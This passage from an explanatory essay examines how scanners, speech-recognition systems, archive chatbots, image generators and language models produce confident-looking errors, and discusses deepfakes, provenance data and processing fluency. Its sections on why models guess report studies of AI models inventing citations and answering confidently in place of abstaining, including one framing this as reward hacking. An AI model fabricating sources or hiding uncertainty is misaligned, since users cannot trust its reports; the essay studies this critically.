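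The substituted digits were as clear as those around them, so readers had no visible reason to check them. A poor photocopy, by contrast, usually leaves faint digits that the reader knows to check. Scanning the page again was also an unreliable check. The WorkCentre 7556 gave different wrong numbers on each of three runs, so comparing the scans would have exposed the problem, but the WorkCentre 7535 gave the same wrong numbers every time.

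Kriesel reported the fault to Xerox on 25 July and published his findings on 1 August. The company first pointed to warnings in its manuals about character substitution and recommended a higher quality setting. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at that setting, and on 12 August Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could alter numbers at every setting. Xerox had to patch hundreds of thousands of machines. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

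Kriesel, who calls this legal assessment amateurish, also argues that a scan made with the lossy method has no legal value, even if nobody ever finds an error in it. That goes too far, since the scan is still decent evidence of, for example, the layout of the rooms. But nobody can tell from the file which digit was on the paper, so anyone who needs the figure has to consult the original sheet.

### Transcripts with passages nobody spoke

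Modern speech recognition computes each word from the audio and the words it has already written, so it can continue a sentence even when the audio provides little information. A transcript can therefore include generated text, though it looks like a direct record of what was said.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's transcription model Whisper on 13,140 clips of about ten seconds each, from interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In one clip, a speaker retelling a story said someone had to call the fire department to rescue the father and the cat. Whisper transcribed the sentence perfectly, then added another about a "blood-soaked stroller". After a speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

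Koenecke and colleagues looked for invented passages by transcribing the same clips in April and May 2023 and selecting transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. One speaker had said only a few words about bread and peanut butter. The first transcript continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second with an instruction to dip sticks in egg wash. The team then checked the selected transcripts by hand and confirmed invented passages in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method would miss any invention that came out the same both times, just as it would miss the errors of the WorkCentre 7535.

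They judged 38% of the 312 affected transcripts harmful. The most common harm was violent, sexual or stereotyping content (19%), followed by invented names, relationships or illnesses (13%). In 8%, the text falsely suggested an authoritative source, for example by sounding like a video presenter or including a link to a website.

Inventions were somewhat more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%), probably because their clips contained more silence. On average, 41% of a clip's duration had no detectable voice when the speaker had aphasia, compared with 15% for the others. When Koenecke and colleagues put these factors into one statistical model, the share of silence and the number of words predicted inventions, but aphasia itself was not a significant predictor. So the system seems to add most where the recording constrains it least, which makes people who pause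 a lot more likely to have invented words attributed to them.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison was biased against Whisper, because they had chosen the clips for Whisper's failures. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) have since found invented text in all seven systems they tested, three of them from Nvidia.

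Rates in later work range from almost zero to over 40%. Barański's team had earlier tested Whisper on clips without speech, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports the results. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) ran a similar test on newer systems, and *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) used standard test recordings of speech.

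| Source of the figure | Systems | Audio | What counted as invented | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper, spring 2023 | Interviews | Phrases or sentences absent from the audio | 1.4% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | Whisper large-v3 | Clips without speech | Any text | 40.3% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Four newer systems | Noise | Any text | 25–36% |
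| Barański and colleagues | Seven systems, 2025 | Company earnings calls, hardest clips only | Words with no match in the sounds | 21–44% |
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* | Six newer systems | Standard test speech | Transcript over 50% longer than the truth, with no word in common | 0.007–1.8% |

The rates differ mostly because the studies used different audio and different definitions of an invention. Barański and colleagues chose the clips on which the seven systems disagreed most, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary calls. The definition in the last row is so strict that it would miss most of the inventions Koenecke and colleagues found. Those usually followed an accurate transcription, so the output still shared many words with what was said. Inventions are probably now rare in clear, continuous speech but still common when there is nothing to transcribe, and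 a long meeting recording contains both kinds of audio.

Someone who has only the transcript will struggle to spot invented words. Barański and colleagues paid ten annotators to mark inventions while listening to the audio, and the annotators agreed well. The team also tested whether inventions stand out in the text alone, by measuring how improbable each transcript was under GPT-2, a small language model. Given one transcript with an invention and one without, this measure would rank the faulty one as more improbable at best 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, ten stock phrases made up 55% of each system's inventions, including "okay" and "thank you", which could occur in any call. Many inventions are harmless, but GPT-4o mini, which the team used to grade severity, judged that more than a quarter of each system's inventions seriously changed the meaning.

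### Answers drawn from an archive

Several archives now offer assistants that answer questions from their holdings. The European Parliament's archives have one called Archibot, the National Library of Luxembourg has another, and the US National Archives has piloted a third. The assistants retrieve digitised documents that match the question and give references with their answers.

Suppose a user asks the Luxembourg assistant what happened on 1 January 1944, and it replies (in this invented example) that a newspaper announced a new coal ration and that the population was growing anxious. The claim about the ration may trace back to the officials' decision through a reporter who wrote it down, a printer who set it, a scanner that copied the page, and software that turned the image into text. Each step can introduce an error, but the reported figure would probably have been different if the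 officials had decided differently. The claim about anxiety might come from a second article, or from the many accounts of wartime in the model's training data. Both claims appear in the same sentence, perhaps with the same reference after it.

The reference lets the user check whether a source supports an archive assistant's answer, but it is harder to check how the assistant selected its sources. In 2024 Archibot based each answer on no more than ten documents, drawn from 75,000 files that had passed a quality check, while the archive held 1.5 million. An answer that "the main objections concerned cost" may therefore summarise those ten documents fairly but misrepresent the wider debate. If the assistant finds no mention of something, that is also only weak evidence that nobody mentioned it, because the relevant page may not have been digitised or may have ranked outside the top ten search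 results.

The other difficulty is interpretation. A document records what an institution chose to write down, and a historian asks why it did so and who was left out. A digitised text may have lost clues that would help, such as a change of ink or a crossed-out line. A model trained mostly on modern text can also interpret an old word in its modern sense. The assistants are still useful for finding documents that share a theme but no keyword, which an ordinary catalogue search would miss, and users doing this go on to read the documents themselves.

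The publicity encourages a different use by presenting the assistant as direct access to history, although it is another intermediary, after the people who wrote, selected and scanned the documents, and the only one that composes a new text for each question. The Parliament's archives announced that they "now speak directly to citizens", and one admirer wrote on LinkedIn that history had become available in a way that was "not intermediated".

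### Altering the source

Changing the source and asking again, as with the capercaillie summary, would also test the answer about the ration of coal. An investigator would:

1. ask the question several times with the original newspaper in the index;
2. change the figure in the article and leave everything else alone;
3. ask the question several more times;
4. compare the change in the answers with the variation among the first set.

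The repetitions are necessary because answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a Thinking Machines Lab experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and produced 80 different texts. A single changed answer could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation when the new answer contains the exact altered figure.

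An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Another document may still contain the old figure, or the model may have learned the true figure so well in training that it repeats it despite the altered document, even though it would ordinarily have relied on the document. The relevant text may also never have reached the model. Ozturk and Aydiner found that, in 118 of 221 selected cases, their own system had cut off the passage containing the answer before the model received it. After they fixed the fault, the passage reached the model in all 221 cases. Because they selected the cases, this isn't an error rate for retrieval systems in general, but it shows that a system can retrieve a document, and could even cite it, without the model having received the relevant passage.

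The planted-words test by Wallat and colleagues changed the surroundings of the fact instead of the fact itself. Their highest figure, 57%, is the rate at which one model cited a tampered document under the condition most likely to mislead it. Ozturk and Aydiner repeat it as the share of citations that lacked faithfulness, which could easily be misread as a finding about everyday answers. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often ordinary commercial assistants form an answer first and find the citation afterwards.

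Speech offers a cleaner version of the test, because each word in a transcript should rest on one short stretch of sound. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the sound of a word or short phrase with silence and measured how much less probable the system then found it. For a word that the system treats as a single token, the measure is

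E = P(word | earlier words, original recording) / P(word | earlier words, recording with the word silenced)

Suppose a speaker says "thank you very much". To use made-up numbers here and in the next example, the system might give "much" a probability of 0.99 with the sound and 0.90 without it, so E is 1.1 and the sound contributed almost nothing. If the speaker says "the vote was seven to four", the probability of "four" might fall from 0.95 to 0.10 without the sound, so E is 9.5. Sailor and colleagues counted the sound's contribution as low when E was 2 or less.

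The researchers tested six systems on nearly 9,000 words and phrases from talks, meetings and audiobooks. Among the single words that a system transcribed correctly, between 33% and 49% had a low contribution, depending on the system. The measure was a good predictor of which words the systems would still write when the audio for them was removed. After the researchers silenced the words and phrases in the recordings, the systems still wrote the low-contribution ones 69% to 96% of the time, compared with at most 17% for the high-contribution ones. A system's accuracy did not show how many of its words had a low contribution. Granite Speech 4.1, which made the fewest errors overall, had one of the two highest shares of low-contribution words.

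Sounds run into each other in speech, so the audio around a silenced word may carry traces of it, and Sailor and colleagues do not claim that the systems worked from language alone. Silencing a word is also a different test from changing it. A system that fills in "much" when the word is silenced may still write "little" when the speaker clearly says "little", and in that case the transcript does depend on what was said. The results therefore do not show that the systems guess a third of what they write. The risk is limited to words that the recording captures badly. If a cough covers the word "four", the transcript may give a likely number in its place, with no mark to distinguish it from numbers that were clearly recorded.

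A user who uploads a document to a chatbot can run a rough version of the altered-source test by editing a figure in the document and asking again. Only the operator can run the test on an archive, and hardly anyone can run it on a model's training data. Even a perfect result shows only that the answer matched the source, not that the source accurately recorded the event. With photographs, that accuracy has recently become much harder to judge.

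### Recordings as a check on testimony

Photographs, film and sound recordings matter partly because people know they exist. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings support our reliance on what other people tell us, and do so in two ways.

A recording can correct a denial after the fact. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. His closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 a senior Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he also resigned.

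The second, which Rini thinks is more important, is deterrence. Witnesses who know that someone may have recorded an event have a reason to be truthful and careful, even if no recording appears. When Donald Trump hinted in 2017 that he might have tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had fired, many observers came to trust Comey more. Comey knew about the Nixon tapes and would have been foolish to lie about a conversation in the same office.

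Deepfakes, recordings that a machine-learning system has fabricated or altered, threaten both functions. Rini worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing genuine recordings. A modern Nixon could say that somebody had synthesised his voice, and a fair-minded listener would have to take the possibility seriously. Something like this had already happened in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had disappeared from view after a stroke. When he appeared in a video in late 2018, some opponents called it machine-generated. The accusation contributed to a failed coup, although the video was probably genuine.

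Rini explains the loss by comparing photographs with paintings. She once saw a painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that she had visited, and felt that something was wrong with it. A photograph showed that the painter had moved the temple to improve the composition. Viewers of the painting had to trust the painter, whereas looking at the photograph was more like seeing the temple again. Rini argues that if anyone can fabricate a recording, recordings become a form of testimony, as the painting was, and can no longer serve as an independent check on testimony.

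Rini acknowledges that photographs have been easy to alter for decades without such a collapse, but she replies that moving images with sound affect people more strongly than still ones. She also points out that the new methods make it easy to answer a challenge, because someone who can generate one recording can also generate a second from another angle, which used to be strong confirmation.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that this account misplaces the source of our trust. People who read a thermometer rely on those who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even though they couldn't name them. Similarly, we can trust a news photograph because photographers and editors work under shared norms and punish those who break them. On this view, recordings never gave us knowledge that didn't depend on other people, so deepfakes can't take such knowledge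 away, though they do make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable.

Many nineteenth-century outdoor photographers combined separate images of land and sky. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert sold scenes of its atrocities that he had made by photographing posed actors and pasting on the heads of real Communards. Films of the Spanish-American War in 1898 included naval battles staged with toy boats. As early as 1869, a New York newspaper reporting on a photographer who sold portraits with ghosts in them asked who could trust a photograph again. American newspapers solved the problem through professional standards rather than better cameras. Around the turn of the century, journalists began to define themselves by a commitment to facts, "fake" changed from a neutral term for a technique into an insult, and press photographers had reputations to lose.

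Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony can only be checked by something other than testimony. Witnesses can check each other, so recordings could remain useful even if they were only as trustworthy as the people who made them. This seems right, and it weakens Rini's prediction of a general collapse. Rini also suspects that recording deters people from lying about public events, so that they lie less than they did before it existed, but this is hard to assess because she offers no measurements.

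But Habgood-Coote's reply works best where someone enforces the norms. A press photographer who fakes a picture can lose their career, but a shopper who fakes a photograph of a rotten mango to get a refund risks little, because the seller will never hear of them again. Habgood-Coote was also reassured by how clumsy deepfakes were, such as one from 2022 in which President Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck. Generated still images, at least, are no longer that clumsy.

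### Whether people can tell generated photographs from real ones

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) cite press reports of customers who allegedly sought refunds from online shops by sending AI-altered pictures of spoiled or damaged goods, which staff could not tell were altered. They tested how well people detect such images. Most earlier research had used faces, but an ordinary dispute is more likely to involve a crack or a stain.

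They collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit as evidence, 20 in each of ten categories, such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts. They left out professional-looking photographs and kept blurry and badly framed ones. GPT-4o described each photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it that also asked for the flaws of an amateur photograph. Six image generators each produced a version of every photograph, making 1,200 synthetic images.

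In an online experiment, 136 people without special training judged whether images were real. They were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators, with 48.5% accuracy for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% for Flux-2-Max. These were among the best generators at the end of 2025, so people are unlikely to do better with current ones.

Tan and colleagues gave the same task to four AI models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. None of the four ever called an authentic photograph synthetic. This sounds impressive until one learns that they detected, on average, only 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A program that answered "real" every time would also never misjudge a real photograph. Suppose that half the pictures a shop receives come from that generator and the rest are genuine. If the model answers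 "real", the chance that the picture is nevertheless synthetic is

P(synthetic, given "real") = (0.5 × 0.941) / (0.5 × 0.941 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.48

The verdict moved the probability from 50% to 48%. A verdict of "synthetic" would be strong evidence, but it is rare. People and models mostly made different mistakes, so combining their judgments should help a little. The four models tended to fail on the same images, so asking a second model adds less than one might expect.

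Training may help people distinguish real images from generated ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) studied 32 analysts employed by the US government in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote presentation by an expert, and then judged 40 different images. Half the analysts started with set A and half with set B, so the researchers could compare results on the same images before and after training. The sets contained portraits and group scenes, about half of them real, and the analysts had no time limit.

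The presentation showed 50 generated images and seven real ones. The clues it covered were malformed hands and teeth, an over-polished look, objects that could not work, impossible shadows and scenes that made no cultural sense. It also included a warning to the analysts against relying on any single clue.

Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7). The gain on real photographs is more interesting because training can simply make people suspicious. In an earlier experiment by Chen and others, described by Kamali and colleagues, people who learned to spot generated faces became nearly 20 points more accurate on those faces but 5 points less accurate on real ones. An analyst presumably sees many more real photographs than generated ones, so if training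 made the analyst more suspicious, false alarms would soon outnumber correct detections.

The intervals are wide, as expected with 32 people. All the analysts received the training, so practice on the first 40 images could explain part of the gain, though they had an incentive to look carefully from the start. A bigger doubt is how long the training will stay useful. It used images from the Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion models of the time, and Tan and colleagues note that clues such as distorted lettering are becoming less reliable.

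People can check the place a picture shows instead of examining the picture more closely. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains and sent people to inspect the bridge. The fake delayed 32 services, but the inspection showed that the damage wasn't real without anyone having to judge the picture.

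### What provenance data proves

When nobody can inspect the bridge, provenance data may help. This is information about where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Tan and colleagues recommend combining it with trained reviewers and AI screening. The best-known provenance standard is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA.

When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. It adds statements such as the time and the type of device, then signs the hash and statements with a secret key. Editing software can add its own signed statements later. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel without recording the change, the hash no longer matches the file.

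A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a certain key vouched for these statements, and that the signed content hasn't changed since. Whether to believe the statements depends on how far one trusts the signer. If the camera at the artificial nest signs its photographs, and nobody has stolen its key or tampered with its clock, the signature is good evidence that light from a scene reached that camera at that time. It doesn't prove that the scene was what it seems, because somebody could have put a stuffed marten beside the nest or held a generated picture in front of the lens. The signature also doesn't cover a caption that someone adds on another website.

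Missing credentials prove very little, because most genuine photographs have none and many websites strip them when resizing an image. Having credentials doesn't prove that an image is a photograph either, because a generator can also sign its output, with a statement that a machine produced it. That statement is useful when present, but a forger will remove it.

Ozturk and Aydiner point out that a signed record of an AI answer can be complete and verifiable even when the answer is wrong. Similarly, a transcript with a signed history would identify the recording and the software used. The transcript could still contain invented sentences, but a reader who doubted one would know which recording to play. If Xerox's scanners had signed their files in 2013, the plan with the wrong room sizes would have passed every signature check, because the scanner replaced the digits before it created the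 file.

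## How fluent wording can hide uncertainty

Generated text can hide uncertainty because the user normally sees only the token that the system picked, not the probabilities of the alternatives. The prose reads the same whether the second choice was much less likely or almost as likely. Some Xerox scanners hid errors in a similar way, printing a wrong 8 as sharply as a right one.

### One answer out of several

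Suppose a user asks when a local museum opened. After the words "The museum opened in", the model gives a probability of 40% to 1987, 35% to 1986 and 25% to 1988. (These numbers are invented, and they treat a year as one token.) If the system always picks the most likely token, it writes "The museum opened in 1987." This sentence expresses no doubt, but it has a 60% chance of being false if the model's probabilities roughly match how often it is right. If the system instead picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one user in three will read 1986, in a sentence that also expresses no doubt.

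When a model writes that something "opened in 1987", the words "opened" and "in" are easy to predict, so the grammar is correct and only the year is uncertain. The text that follows doesn't show this uncertainty, because the model generates it from text that already contains "1987". For example, it may go on to mention a thirtieth anniversary in 2017. The two dates agree only because the model based the second on the first, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is correct.

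The model could have written "in the late 1980s", which would be true under all three possibilities. But models often give a precise answer even when the user invites them not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His real birthday is in the autumn. A user who asked only once would have seen a single date, with no sign that another attempt would give a different one.

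The hidden probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 40% are right about 40% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the outputs they want. The probabilities inside a finished model are therefore an imperfect guide to whether its answers are right, but experiments with users have shown that they are still a much better guide than the tone of its sentences.

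### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if the training text contained none. Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them:

1. Take true statements from the kind of text the model trained on, and mix them with an equal number of plausible false ones.
2. Use the model to sort them, by calling a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above a certain cut-off.
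3. Where no pattern separates true from false, as with the birthdays of people the model never read about, it will sort badly.
4. If the model passes a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a substantial probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects many true statements, the probability that should have gone to them goes largely to false ones.

The result is a lower limit on false output:

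share of outputs that are false ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures the model's miscalibration at the cut-off. For birthdays, V/E is very small because each person has 364 wrong dates. If a well-calibrated model can sort unseen birthdays no better than a coin toss, the limit is close to 1, as expected for someone guessing among 365 dates.

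According to a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once is an estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, of how much remains unseen. The birthdays that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has recorded many species only once should expect to see many more that aren't yet recorded.

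References to books and articles do not fit the once-only rule. Most publications appear in many places, such as library catalogues and other papers' reference lists, so few should be facts that appear only once, yet models have notoriously invented them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it means the rule explains little about invented references, which matter most to someone checking sources.

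Neither result makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The limit doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Pretraining discourages such poor calibration, but later training could allow it. Kalai and colleagues think that later training mostly fails to teach models to say "I don't know" because of how developers grade them.

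Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

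| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The model o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model, whose answers users have far better reason to trust.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the cost of an error as part of the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

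p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 50%, an error costs one point. Naming 1987 as the museum's opening year would then have an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

Four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were tested with a simple precaution in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. When the question didn't state a penalty for errors, the precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it would have raised the model's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 if each error had cost a point. When the question stated the scoring, the precaution helped all four models at every penalty. If errors cost nothing, the model used the comparison to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. At penalties of three and nine points,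 all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

This is good evidence that accuracy rankings penalise a useful precaution, but weaker evidence that they cause models to guess, because that depends on how developers use the scores.

### How far rewards explain guessing

Changing the reward in training seems to change behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports a 2026 experiment that gave "I don't know" moderate credit during reinforcement learning. Wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

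Stating a penalty in the prompt works less reliably. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 models on 1,273 medical questions. The models could answer "I don't know" and, under some conditions, faced heavy penalties for errors. They got 6% to 36% of the questions wrong, but none ever answered "I don't know". On harder, graduate-level science questions, several models did abstain, and GPT-4o did so 21% of the time when the penalty for an error was 100 points.

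Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models responded to being offered a phrase for abstaining, but hardly at all to the stakes. Across 12 versions of these models, a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. This may be partly a weakness of small models, since the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. It may also reflect a gap in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to adjust to a stated target, after an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

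Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether 12 open models at different stages of training invented citations when answering 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Later training raised the rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made the later-stage models fabricate much more, while the three original pretrained models fabricated slightly less. A simple scoring program that used only surface features of the citations, and not whether the works existed, scored the later-stage answers higher 86% of the time because they cited more.

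These results fit the view that training rewards the appearance of support. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. Naboulsi notes that instruction-following could explain the other results, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply citations when asked. Testing which explanation is right would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models.

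In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a language model has to continue the text and cannot withhold an answer, so it cannot meaningfully choose to guess. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not what is true. They conclude that only a separate program, which checks claims against a structured database and blocks those that fail, can stop hallucination.

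The first part of this is unconvincing, because a model can generate "I don't know" like any other continuation, and gpt-5-thinking-mini produced some form of it for half the questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that such abstentions are only learnt patterns, which may be true, but a learnt pattern is useful to the reader if it appears more often where the answer would have been wrong. Their second point is stronger. If the training text repeats a mistake, the model can give that mistake a high probability, and rewarding the model for admitting uncertainty will not help when its probabilities show none.

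*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two explanations besides the incentive account. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' claim, since a model can fail to give the correct answer without stating a false one. The other is human preference. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, models sound sure partly because raters reward confident wording.

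### Why easy reading feels like truth

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". It affects what people believe even when it has nothing to do with the content. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half the statements named well-known cities and half named obscure ones, and half of those about obscure cities were false. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read.

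Reber and Schwarz showed students statements, including one about where Osorno is, in colours that made them easier or harder to read, and asked whether each was true. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easier ones significantly more often, even though a statement's colour is no evidence of its truth. Each statement appeared only once, so the students could not have been responding to its familiarity from earlier in the experiment.

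A clear typeface makes statements seem truer, but the effect is small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of about 0.49 for repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. Other experiments tested features closer to fluent wording than typeface is. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review, includes one in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than unrhymed ones. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes a similar result for speech that is easy to understand. None of these experiments used generated text, so they give a reason to expect that smooth answers will seem truer, but they don't measure how much truer.

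*Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people learn from experience to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, because statements that are easy to process do tend to be true. For example, many people repeat a fact partly because it is right, and the repetition makes it familiar. In one experiment, a learning phase reversed the usual relationship, so that easy statements tended to be false. Participants then judged easy statements less true. The reversal learnt through colour contrast also carried over to repeated statements.

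Chatbot users might also learn to reverse the link between fluency and truth, but what they learn from one kind of fluency may not transfer to another. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that a reversal learnt with colour contrast did not carry over to repetition, and that the link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse in the first place. Chatbot users also get worse feedback than the participants in these experiments, because most wrong answers are never discovered.

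### When fluency is evidence

Using fluency as a clue to truth can be perfectly rational. Bayes' theorem gives the condition. In terms of odds, it is

odds after reading = odds before × P(fluent, if careful) / P(fluent, if careless)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose half of all writers are careful and half are careless, and that 80% of the careful ones write fluently but only 40% of the careless ones do. The odds that a writer is careful start at 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so fluent writing is evidence of care and raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

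Now suppose the texts come from a language model, half of them are supported by evidence, and 99% of both the supported and the unsupported ones are fluent. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a fluent text still has a 50% chance of being supported. Fluency is evidence only when it is more common in one group than in the other. A reader who still applies the ratio of 2 from human writers will give a fluent text a 67% chance of being supported. If unsupported texts were fluent more often than supported ones, which is unlikely, fluency would be evidence against a text.

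In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) use this ratio to make an argument about science. They argue that looking convincing used to be a passable sign of being true, because it was hard to produce something convincing without doing the work. Generative systems can produce convincing outputs whether or not anything supports them. The probability of a convincing result when the claim is false (the denominator) therefore rises towards the probability when it is true (the numerator), and the ratio falls towards 1.

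Some researchers use image generators to reconstruct, from a brain scan, what a person was looking at. Viewers are too impressed by a sharp, detailed picture of the right kind of object because they compare it with all the pictures they imagine the system could have drawn. But the generator may produce only a limited range of typical pictures, and it can produce a photorealistic one even when the brain data contribute almost nothing.

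Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate the mistake with made-up numbers. The viewer imagines 1,000,000 possible pictures, so a convincing match by luck seems to have a one in a million chance. The system produces the equivalent of only 50, so the actual chance is one in 50. If a genuine reconstruction looks convincing 90% of the time, the viewer perceives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.000001, or 900,000, when the real one is 0.9/0.02, or 45. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the difference "phantom evidence". Higher resolution widens the imagined range but not the real one, so it adds only phantom evidence. More detail and polish in text would have the same effect.

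An early test that Kamitani and Shirakawa cite suggests that generation had only partly broken the link at that time. Reviewers took 32% of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. Even if they had accepted every genuine abstract, the likelihood ratio for "looks genuine" would have been 1/0.32, or about 3. With equal numbers of each kind, an abstract that looked genuine would have had at most a 76% chance of being so. Looking genuine was still some evidence, but models have since become better writers. The test also measured whether reviewers could tell who wrote an abstract, not whether the study behind it was sound, and a human can write up an unsound study too.

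Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that each step after the original data have been recorded can preserve or lose information about the target, but cannot add any. This follows from a theorem of information theory, and it holds as long as no information about the target gets in by another route. They regard such routes mainly as contamination, for instance when the right answers leak into an experiment. The claim needs more care when applied to chatbots, because when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a document, the model's training may supply a relevant fact that the document lacks, such as the finding about badgers in the capercaillie study.

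### Accounts that leave out failed attempts

Fluent accounts can also mislead by what they omit. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare research to fishing. A big catch on a single trip is impressive, whereas someone who goes out dozens of times and reports only the largest catch will nearly always have something to show. They give a formula for the effect. If one attempt has a probability g of looking convincing by luck, the probability that at least one of m independent attempts does so is

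1 − (1 − g)^m

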